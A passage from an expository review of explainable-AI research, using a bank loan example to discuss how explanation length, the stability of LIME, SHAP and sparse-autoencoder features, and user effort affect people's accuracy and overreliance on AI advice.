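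Students with a tree were much more accurate than students without one, but accuracy was very similar across the three tree depths. Students with the deepest tree took roughly three times as long per decision as students with the shallowest, so a tree with one test was enough when judged by accuracy and time.

The students' own ratings pointed the other way. They reported better understanding and more trust with deeper trees. Trust in the AI was generally lower with a tree of depth one or two than with no tree at all. In contrast, Lage's participants had rated longer rules as harder to use. The two findings are compatible, because the Cardiff students rated how complete, detailed and accurate the explanation was as well as how helpful. People can find a long explanation tiresome and still believe it more. (Lage and colleagues' participants also had a financial reason to dislike long rules,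 since finishing faster meant a higher hourly rate.)

It isn't clear whether the extra trust was a mistake. Deeper trees can copy a model more closely, so the deepest may have deserved more trust than the others. The students also didn't have to catch an unreliable AI's errors. With only about 14 students per group, the study could have missed moderate differences in accuracy between depths.

### Longer answers from language models

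A language model can produce an explanation of any length on request, so the effect of length is easy to test. These explanations give reasons for an answer but may not describe how the model reached it.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people saw questions with a model's answers and judged how likely each answer was to be right. In the main experiment, 179 people saw long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words), or only a statement of how sure the model was (9 words). The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all long since superseded.

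Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong. People rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would give 50%. In a companion experiment, the models' internal probabilities scored about 75% to 78% on this measure, so they contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey. People's judgements were better when the analysis included only cases where the wording ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence.

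Later work suggests that content matters more than length. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of facts, statistics and citations in AI answers shown to 304 people. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), differences in word count did not significantly predict which product people chose (odds ratio 1.24, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.84). Given that interval, length could still have an effect, though a smaller one than the study found for the explanations' framing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied style and found a pattern similar to that of Steyvers and colleagues. Persuasive explanations made people rely on the AI more, including when it was wrong, and take longer, without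 making them more accurate on average.

When models reason at length before answering, readers who take length as a sign of care may trust wrong answers more than right ones. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) analysed ten such models on mathematics and science problems and found that, for the same question, shorter reasoning went with more accurate answers, but it did not measure readers' trust. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), who had to find errors in a model's written reasoning, complained that it was too long, repetitive and badly organised.

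In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people who said they knew the solution to a problem judged the AI's answer most accurately when they saw no explanation.

### Trading faithfulness for brevity

The refused applicant's SHAP explanation shows what the bank gives up by shortening. Seven features take the score from the average applicant's 0.75 to her 0.58: missed payments (−0.12), card balance (−0.08), income (+0.05), existing debt (−0.04), years in the job (+0.03), recent credit applications (−0.02) and savings (+0.01). Suppose the bank shows only the largest few:

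| Features shown | Score they imply | Distance from 0.58 | Influence left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0 | 0% |

The last column ignores signs, so that influences in opposite directions don't cancel out.

The loss in faithfulness depends on how the bank measures it. Every row implies a score below 0.70, so one feature is enough if an explanation only has to reproduce the refusal. If it has to come within 0.02 of the score, the bank needs three features. But those three leave out existing debt, one of the few things the applicant might be able to change, so an explanation for her would need at least four.

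The extra features probably add little reading time. If each takes two seconds to read, about the time an extra output term added for Lage's participants, an officer would need eight more seconds to read seven features than to read three. This estimate is a rough extrapolation from puzzles about aliens, and it doesn't measure whether the extra features would distract the officer.

Readers are also unlikely to notice what a short explanation omits. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's displayed reasoning. When the error was a missing step, people overlooked it and still relied heavily on the model in 27.5% of trials, compared with 14.5% when the error was a contradiction. The bank could reduce this risk by adding a line such as "four smaller factors account for 29% of the influence on this score".

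### What would justify a size limit

Rosenfeld suggested limiting explanations to about seven rules or features, based on Miller's work on memory. Miller's limit applies to items that people hold in mind at once, and as Lage and colleagues point out, one item can be a complex idea. For example, "CIAFBINSA" is nine letters, but only three items to anyone who knows the CIA, FBI and NSA. A loan officer also has the explanation on the screen and doesn't need to memorise it. The limit of seven is therefore a guess, and only an experiment on explanations can support it.

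To find out whether five features is the right limit for its officers, the bank would randomly assign them to see no explanation or one with two, three, five, seven or ten features, using the same model and applications throughout. The features should be about equally familiar at every size, or the bank might mistake the effect of an obscure seventh feature for the effect of having seven. The test must include cases where the model's advice is wrong. The bank would also report how faithful the explanation is at each size.

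Five features would be the right limit if officers' decisions improved up to five and then got worse, and if the same happened with new officers and new applications. If decisions stopped improving at five but didn't get worse, five would still be sensible because longer explanations take more time. If accuracy were the same at every size, as it was for the three Cardiff trees, the experiment would give no reason to choose five, and the bank should use the shortest explanation that is faithful enough for its purpose. If the best size changed whenever the bank substituted clearer features, the bank should limit the total difficulty of the features instead of their number.

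None of these studies comes close to such a result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared only two sizes, and neither Lage and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues found a size at which accuracy began to fall. The experiment would also have to be large. Detecting a gain of three percentage points takes about 2,700 decisions per group, so six groups need 16,200 decisions, or about 400 officers with 40 applications each. A single bank could more realistically compare three features with seven. That would show which is better for its officers, but not where the limit is.

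## What does an unstable explanation show?

A loan officer can easily read a three-feature explanation, but may get two different sets of three features by running LIME twice on the same refusal. Researchers call this instability, but they also use the word for several other things. Gawantka, Just and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations*, compared earlier definitions and found that "stability", "consistency", "continuity" and "reliability" overlap. Schäfer, Vanek and Wiese, in *Quantifying Explanation Stability and Robustness*, use "stability" for whether similar cases get similar explanations, and "robustness" for whether an explanation survives tiny artificial changes to the input.

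It is clearer to ask what changed between the two explanations:

| What changes | What stays the same | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Model, application, method | An officer runs LIME twice on one refusal |
| The input | Model, method | Two applicants differ by ten euros a month in income |
| The method's data | Model, application, method | SHAP takes its reference from a new sample of applicants |
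| The model | Application, method | The bank retrains on a fresh sample of its records |
| The method | Model, application | An officer compares LIME with SHAP |

Rosenfeld's S penalty compares explanations generated from resampled data, which could mean either drawing new reference applicants for SHAP or retraining the model. New reference applicants can change SHAP's reference score, and therefore each feature's share, even if the model stays the same. A larger reference sample would mostly fix that, but it wouldn't help if the model relied on different features each time the bank trained it.

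### Where LIME's randomness comes from

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, describe how LIME works on data in rows and columns, like the bank's:

1. LIME estimates the average and spread of each feature from the bank's records.
2. It draws artificial applications at random, treating the features as independent of one another.
3. It gives each artificial application a weight, exp(−d²/γ²), where d is its distance from the real application and γ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
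4. It runs the bank's model on all of them.
5. It selects the few features that best account for the model's scores.
6. It fits a weighted sum of those features to the scores.

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, list the defaults as 5,000 artificial cases and γ = 0.75√F, where F is the number of features. For the bank's ten features, γ is about 2.4, and an artificial application at that distance gets a weight of 0.37.

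Only the second step is random. The others always give the same result for the same artificial applications, but selecting features can turn a small sampling error into a visible change. Suppose existing debt and recent credit applications are close to tied for third place in the explanation. With unlimited samples, their weights would be 0.040 and 0.038, but each run estimates them with a standard error of 0.005. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the wrong feature comes third in 39% of runs.

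More samples reduce this error. Sixteen times as many would cut the 39% to 13%, and a hundred times as many would cut it to 0.2%. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a model with 1,000 decision trees, so 500,000 would have taken about five minutes. The bank could also fix the random seed, the number that determines the draw. LIME would then return the same list every time, but the list would still depend on the bank's choice of seed.

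Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples count for less. This is less true of models with many features. Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a credit model with 100 variables and found that almost all of them got similar, low weights. With so many variables, all the artificial cases are about equally far from the real one, so weighting them by distance no longer picks out a neighbourhood. Many variables are also nearly tied, so the lists change from run to run.

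### Measuring overlap and sensitivity

Suppose one run lists income, existing debt and the age of the oldest account, and another lists income, existing debt and years in the job. Three measures of their similarity give different scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Score | Average score for two random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 2 shared / 4 distinct | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chance-corrected index | (2 − 0.9) / (3 − 0.9) | 0.52 | 0 |
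| Variable Stability Index | 2 shared / 3 listed | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The chance-corrected index subtracts the overlap that random choice would produce on average. Two lists of three features, each drawn at random from the same ten, share an average of 3 × 3/10 = 0.9 features. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 when the overlap is equal to the chance average.

Visani and colleagues' Variable Stability Index divides the number of shared features by the length of the list and averages the result over all pairs of runs, so ten runs give 45 comparisons. It doesn't correct for chance, which matters most when lists are long. If each list had eight of the ten features, random lists would score 0.80 on average. None of the three measures accounts for the weights, so income could change from helping the applicant to hurting her without lowering the score. Visani and colleagues therefore added a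 second index that checks whether each feature's weights agree across runs, within statistical error.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured sensitivity to small changes in the input with a local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

x is the application, Φ(x) is its explanation as a list of weights, and x′ is any neighbour, meaning an application within a small distance of x. The bars denote the length of the difference. If a neighbour 0.1 units away has weights that differ by 0.03 for card balance and 0.04 for existing debt, the explanations are 0.05 apart and the ratio is 0.5. L is the largest ratio among the neighbours the evaluator tries.

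L depends on the units, because measuring income in euros instead of thousands of euros changes the distances. Partly for this reason, no particular value of L counts as stable, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the estimates only to compare methods. L can also mix variation between identical runs with variation caused by changing the input. If LIME's weights move by 0.02 between identical runs, comparing the applicant with a neighbour only 0.001 away gives a ratio of about 20 even if the change in input had no effect. An evaluator should therefore average many runs for each application before computing L.

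### LIME and SHAP on repeated runs

Amparore and colleagues built LEAF, a Python package that explains the same case repeatedly and averages the Jaccard similarity of the resulting feature lists. In 2021 they used it to test LIME and SHAP on four data sets and six types of model, explaining each case 50 times. Both methods were sometimes unstable, especially on neural networks and support vector machines. Whether the model had classified the case correctly made little difference to stability.

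SHAP was perfectly repeatable on the data set with ten features because the software could evaluate every subset of the features, which exact Shapley values require. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and the standard software's default limit was 2,048 plus twice the number of features. If the bank added two features to its model, there would be 4,096 subsets, so SHAP would have to sample them and its results could vary from run to run. Amparore and colleagues found that SHAP was no longer reliably more stable than LIME on the three data sets with 15 or more features.

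In one example from Amparore and colleagues, a model used ten features to predict whether someone was a frequent caffeine user. SHAP returned the same four features in all 50 runs, while LIME's list varied. But LIME's explanation matched the model's behaviour around that person better, scoring 0.762 against SHAP's 0.375. This measure favours LIME because LIME fits its explanation to this kind of neighbourhood. SHAP did better when the explanations were used to try to change the prediction. An evaluator could not have predicted either result from SHAP's perfect repeatability.

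A more recent comparison is Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*. A process monitor predicts how an ongoing process, such as a hospital case, will end from the events so far. Yaacov and colleagues' method, AC4PM, generates similar sequences of events, finds those for which the prediction differs, and ranks events by how few changes were needed. They ran each method ten times on ten cases from each of 22 data sets. The Variable Stability Index, averaged over data sets, was as follows:

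| Method | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| AC4PM | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| SHAP (ten data sets) | 0.72 | 0.93 |

SHAP ran out of memory on the other twelve. Yaacov and colleagues conclude that LIME's stability depends heavily on the type of model, and SHAP's less so. This holds for how the data sets rank, but SHAP's scores could also drop sharply from one model to another. On three data sets, they were between 0.77 and 0.97 for XGBoost and between 0.23 and 0.34 for the neural network.

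Some of LIME's better scores probably reflect the length of its explanations. LIME and AC4PM had similar average scores for the neural network on five related data sets (0.74 and 0.75), but LIME's explanations contained an average of 78% of the events in a case, compared with 7% for AC4PM's. Two random lists that each contain 78% of the events would share about 78% of their entries, so LIME's 0.74 is no better than chance. This comparison is rough because it uses averages, but the gap between the methods is large.

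### Sparse autoencoders trained twice

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to reconstruct the activity inside another network, such as a language model, using only a few of its many thousands of features at a time. They then label each feature by what activates it, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency. If the features are the language model's own basic units, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find them again. Like running LIME twice, this tests whether the explanation stays the same when the model hasn't changed, but it takes much more computation.

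Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one. Each feature has one list of numbers for detecting it and another for writing it back into the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both lists gave the same match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1). Only 42% of features were shared on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% on the much larger Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

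Many of the unshared features still made sense to a reader. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to word fragments. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activity but doesn't give a full list of the features the model "truly" uses.

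Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones, since removing them hardly affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many as in the comparison with stable features. Although the individual unstable features differed between runs, together they covered much the same region of the network's activity each time. Their instability therefore undermines claims about any one of them, but may not undermine claims about the whole region.

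Training settings make a large difference to how many features are stable. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders at each of three settings for how many features could be active at once. The share of stable features was 64% at the 64-feature setting, 56% at 128 and only 3% at 256. They could also use a single autoencoder to predict which features were stable, which could spare researchers some retraining. Their predictor ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time.

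An autoencoder may need much less training data to perform well than to learn stable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). For one design, training on 5 million tokens gave almost as good a reconstruction, but only 2% of features closely matched those of the autoencoder trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that researchers check whether features reproduce before treating individual features as scientific findings.

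Apparent stability can also come from a shared starting point. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of one design, the archetypal autoencoder, to its runs starting from the same initial weights, which is similar to fixing LIME's random seed.

### Why a stable explanation can be wrong

Suppose the bank replaced LIME with a program that always printed "missed payments, card balance, existing debt". The program would get a perfect Jaccard similarity and a Lipschitz estimate of zero, even though it never used the model.

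The data-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), catches this. It is the label-scrambling check that Rosenfeld mentions alongside S. Explanations of a model trained on shuffled labels should differ from those of the original model. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods for highlighting parts of images were largely insensitive to what the model had learned.

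At the bank, the evaluator would shuffle the records of who repaid. The overlap between explanations should then fall, though not necessarily to zero, because a method that must always name three features will repeat some of them by chance. For lists of three features from ten, the Jaccard similarity should fall to about 0.2. A program that printed three random features would also pass this test, so the bank needs to test for repeatability too.

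As a related check, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features reappeared from run to run, but automatic labelling could still give them high scores. Stability distinguished the trained model from the random one, so it was more informative than plausible labels.

Sometimes an explanation should change when the input changes slightly. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that sends inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches, which may use entirely different features. Suppose the bank's model uses existing debt for applicants who earn less than €3,000 a month and card balance for everyone else. Applicants earning €2,990 and €3,010 should then get different explanations. Schäfer and colleagues' robustness test compares only slightly changed cases that get the same prediction, but this restriction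 wouldn't help if the model refused both applicants for different reasons.

When the correct explanations differ, forcing the method's two explanations to agree makes at least one of them wrong. Suppose the applicants are a distance d apart, the correct explanations differ by Δ, and the method's Lipschitz estimate can't exceed L. The method's explanations can then differ by at most Ld, so by the triangle inequality at least one of them is off by at least (Δ − Ld)/2. If income is in thousands of euros, d is 0.02. If the correct weight of 0.5 moves from debt to card balance, Δ is about 0.71. With L = 1, at least one applicant's explanation is off by 0.34 or more.

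*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows how a method's settings affect this trade-off for SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slopes over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME, a variant of LIME. For both, L is at most the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the noise. Doubling σ halves this limit, but the explanation then describes a wider area and may miss what the model does near the applicant. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the most stable LIME explanation that still fits the model well enough. Requiring a good enough fit first and then seeking stability seems right, provided the bank decides in advance how close the fit must be.

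The same formula shows why an unstable explanation may reflect the model, since a steeper model allows larger changes in the explanation. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) similarly concludes that explanations tend to be stable around an input where the model changes smoothly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP explanations were fairly stable on a linear model but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs on a neural network. Their finding doesn't show how much of that variation was error in the explanations.

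Tests on models with known workings can show this more directly. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on two simple types of model, logistic regression and naive Bayes. LIME was the least stable of the three but the most accurate by two measures of similarity to the correct explanation.

Autoencoders show a similar trade-off. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, an older design had almost no unstable features (0.3%, against 10% for the main design) but accounted for less of the variation in GPT-2's activity (83%, against 89%). Greater stability doesn't always mean lower accuracy, however. A third design had fewer unstable features than the main one (4%) and accounted for slightly more of the variation (90%), though it kept more features active at once.

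### When two methods disagree

Two repeatable methods can give different explanations of the same refusal because they define importance differently. Amparore and colleagues point out that a feature is important in LIME if small changes to the applicant's value alter the output, and in SHAP if the applicant's value gives a different output from the reference value.

Suppose the applicant has missed three payments and the model applies the same penalty to anyone who has missed at least one. Going from three to two would not change her score, so LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives missed payments almost no weight. SHAP compares her with typical applicants, who have missed none, and gives missed payments −0.12. Both values are correct. She needs LIME's to decide whether clearing one missed payment would help, and SHAP's to learn what set her apart from other applicants.

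Other disagreements are only sampling noise. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge on the same explanation as the number of samples grows. If the two disagree on a refusal, the bank can take more samples until they agree. If LIME and SHAP still disagree after both have enough samples, the bank has to decide which question it wants answered, since averaging their weights would answer neither.

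### Telling the method from the model

When explanations change after the bank retrains its model, either the method or the model could be responsible. To find out, the bank could train five models on fresh samples of its records and run the method ten times on each, always for the same applicant. It would then compare lists from the same model with lists from different models. These are three possible results, in average Jaccard similarity:

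| Runs on the same model | Runs on different models | Main source of instability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.50 | The method |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | The difference between models |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | Little instability |

In the first case, the method's explanations differ about as much when the model stays the same as when it changes. The bank should increase the number of samples or replace the method before drawing any conclusion about its models. It should also keep the method's reference data the same throughout, or it could mistake a change in that data for a change in the model.

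In the second case, the models probably use different features, even if they all refuse the applicant. The bank can check by changing one feature of her application at a time and scoring it again with each model. If clearing her missed payments raises the score in two models but not in the other three, the explanations should differ. If all five scores respond the same way to every change, including changes to several features at once, the method is exaggerating differences that don't affect her.

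Nudges need a different control because the model may treat neighbouring applicants differently for good reason. The bank could train a linear model on the same records and use LIME to explain its scores for both applicants. A linear model gives each feature the same weight everywhere, so if LIME's weights for the two applicants still differ after averaging over many runs, LIME is causing the difference. If the weights match for the linear model but differ for the neural network, the bank should vary the features whose weights differ and check whether the network's scores respond differently for the two applicants. This test would reveal a threshold like the one at €3,000.

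Even when an explanation method faithfully reports an unstable model, the instability is still a problem for the bank. Five equally accurate models might refuse the same applicant for five different sets of reasons, so the reasons in her refusal notice would depend on which model the bank deployed. A more stable explanation method wouldn't change that. The bank would have to train the model differently, for instance by combining several models into one, and then repeat the whole procedure on new samples to check that the combined model's reasons stay the same.

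## Is user effort a cost or a safeguard?

A bank that has found a stable explanation method must still decide how much work the method should require of its users. Designers usually treat this work as a burden and try to remove it. Some researchers add work on purpose because people who do none tend to accept whatever the system recommends.

### Before, during and after the explanation

Some of the work comes before there is anything to read. SHAP needs a reference applicant, LIME needs a neighbourhood width (γ), and someone has to decide how many features to show. These settings can change the explanation a lot. Suppose the refused applicant's card balance is 85% of her limit, and the model would keep scoring her 0.58 until the balance fell below 50%, then score her 0.71. Five artificial applications differ only in card balance, and every 20 points count as a distance of 1:

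| Card balance | Score | Weight in the fit, γ = 0.5 | Weight in the fit, γ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| 65% | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 45% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.06 |

With γ at 0.5, only the first two applications count. They have the same score, so the fitted line is flat and LIME gives card balance no influence. With γ at 2.4, LIME's default for ten features, the line rises by 0.048 for every 20 points off the balance. If existing debt has a steady effect of 0.02 per step, it ranks above card balance in the first explanation and below it in the second. Random sampling doesn't cause this difference, so more samples wouldn't remove it. Both explanations are correct, because paying off a little won't help the applicant but paying off a lot will. But an officer who doesn't know the setting can't tell whether the explanation applies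 to a small payment or a large one.

Other methods require the user to supply examples. With concept-activation testing (TCAV), a user can test whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras by supplying striped pictures and random ones. The method finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets, then checks how often a small move in that direction raises the score for "zebra". To test its own network for the concept of an overstretched borrower, the bank would have to choose files of such borrowers, and two analysts might choose different files.

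Personalised explanations also need input from users in advance. Each participant in Zhong and Negre's study had to rate 12 films under various imagined circumstances before the researchers could explain a recommendation. The researchers described those circumstances using only four of the twelve available factors, partly to reduce the work for participants. The reported rating times of 5 to 8 seconds do not include any of this preparation.

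*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) lists what five explanation methods in a loan-approval tool required from the user. For SHAP, a counterfactual and a decision tree, the user only had to ask. For the other two, the user had to pick a feature from a menu to see how it affects decisions in general, or enter new values to see how the model would treat a different applicant.

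The user reads and checks an explanation for every case, perhaps against the file, whereas a developer can choose γ once for the whole bank. Two extra minutes on each of 10,000 applications add up to 333 hours, so a week spent finding good settings would soon save more time than it took if it made the explanations quicker to check.

### What the measures miss

Researchers measure user effort by timing people and counting their inputs, clicks or turns of dialogue. They also ask people how hard the work was, usually with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate the task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they did.

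Click counts, task times and NASA-TLX scores don't show what a user's effort went into. One click might open the explanation or confirm a decision that took ten minutes. The recorded time is the same for an officer who spends three minutes looking for the right menu and one who spends them wondering whether the model misjudged the applicant. If both officers found the work demanding, both would also have high NASA-TLX scores.

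Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 user studies and found a related confusion. Researchers often combine measures of how people engage with an explanation and measures of outcomes, such as the accuracy of people's answers, although the two often don't match. Many of the studies also used screenshots or mock-ups, which participants couldn't question, so these studies couldn't measure the effort of asking questions.

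### Two extra minutes on a refused loan

Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, tested whether people benefit from being able to explore an explanation. They copied an IBM demonstration in which a neural network refuses a loan to a customer called John, and a short text tells him which of his figures fell outside the acceptable range. Their interactive version added links to this text. Each link opened a summary that answered basic questions about a term, such as why, how and when, and contained further links. The summaries came from more than 60 web pages about credit and IBM's software.

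The analysis covered 97 people, each of whom used one version to answer seven questions, such as how an account can become delinquent. People with the interactive version gave more correct answers (p = 0.036) but rated it as more cumbersome (p = 0.004). Their median time was also about two minutes longer and they were less satisfied, but neither of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.125 and p = 0.245).

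The two minutes are hard to interpret because people with the static version were allowed to search the web, and many did. Both groups therefore worked to find information, and the study compares two ways of doing so. Sovrano and Vitali also designed five of the seven questions to require at least two or three linked summaries, which a real applicant might not need. The evidence for better answers is fairly weak, since the test was one-sided and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

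The extra effort in this study went into finding information, and Sovrano and Vitali suggest reducing it by letting people type specific questions. Participants did not have to judge whether the refusal was right.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) makes the most developed argument that effort is a cost. In their account, people who receive AI advice can either rely on it, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the advice. They weigh the effort of each option against what they expect to gain. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the advice much easier than solving the task, because otherwise it gives people no new reason to check.

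Suppose an officer at the bank believes that 20% of the model's recommendations are wrong, that a check would reveal every mistake, and that catching one is worth ten minutes of her time. A check is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes to her. She will do it if the explanation cuts the time to one minute, but not if it only cuts it to five. If she believed that 3% of the recommendations were wrong, a check would have to take less than 18 seconds. The bank may value a caught mistake far more than she does, because it bears the loss on a bad loan.

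Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five studies with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them real, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. The main explanation highlighted the AI's route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The table gives estimated reductions in overreliance in the units of the researchers' statistical model, which are not percentage points:

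| Change | Maze | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the highlighted route | Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding the highlighted route | Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Adding the highlighted route | Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighting the route instead of describing it in words | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighting the route instead of describing it in words | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
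| Raising the bonus per correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted route gave a clear benefit only in hard mazes, which took the most work to solve alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route but were harder to follow, and people who had them relied on wrong advice about as much as people with no explanation. In an exploratory study, 15 people saw an even more obvious explanation, which turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

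The last study measured how much participants valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or 50 for doing it with an explanation as well. If they chose the explanation, the next offer for that option was lower, and otherwise it was higher. After five choices, the number of credits a person would give up for the explanation showed how much they valued it. People valued the highlighted route about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 credits more than written directions.

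These results support the cost account well, but the explanations were unusually easy to check. A maze route that goes through a wall proves that the AI is wrong, but an officer can quickly read a LIME explanation that puts missed payments first and still not know whether the prediction is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that users can't necessarily tell from methods such as SHAP whether a prediction is correct. The bank could make its explanations easier to check by linking each feature to the record behind it, so that an officer could see at once that a "missed payment" was a clerical error. She would still have no quick way to tell whether the model had weighed accurate facts badly.

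### Making people think first

Other researchers make it harder to accept advice without thinking. They call these measures cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. In one design, they had to click to see the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they gave their own answer first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low.

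The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient to remove in a quarter of cases. These are the results for that first choice:

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people with no AI still did much better on the cases where the AI was wrong. The designs also didn't raise overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people in the forcing designs chose correctly about 67% of the time, versus about 72% when the explanation appeared at once. The designs therefore seem to have made people a little more sceptical of both good and bad advice.

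Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but no more difficult to work with. On average, they trusted and preferred these designs slightly less, but the differences were not significant. Greater trust in and preference for a design correlated with worse performance when the AI was wrong, which is a clearer sign of a conflict between liking a design and performing well with it.

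The benefit also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both ingredients right from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the share went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. Both groups improved at choosing the ingredient to remove.

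Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions work by making it take more effort to rely on the AI. If so, the two approaches are compatible, because a highlighted route makes checking easier and a forcing function reduces the effort people save by skipping the check. But the three forcing designs made very different demands. The 30-second wait required no work, yet its results did not differ significantly from those of making people answer first. The researchers' explanation is that people use the wait to form their own answer, which is plausible, but the experiment couldn't observe whether they did.

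### Prompts in AI-assisted writing

Later researchers have applied the idea to longer AI outputs. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, for which an AI had produced a plan and a draft. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, for example a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group only reviewed the output. Another also had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A third had to identify the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. A fourth did both.

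People who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, but they did significantly better only than people who answered the question about failure (p = 0.008), not than people who had no question. NASA-TLX ratings, without the item on physical demand, did not differ significantly between the groups. People found having both questions the most helpful, but this didn't significantly reduce overreliance either.

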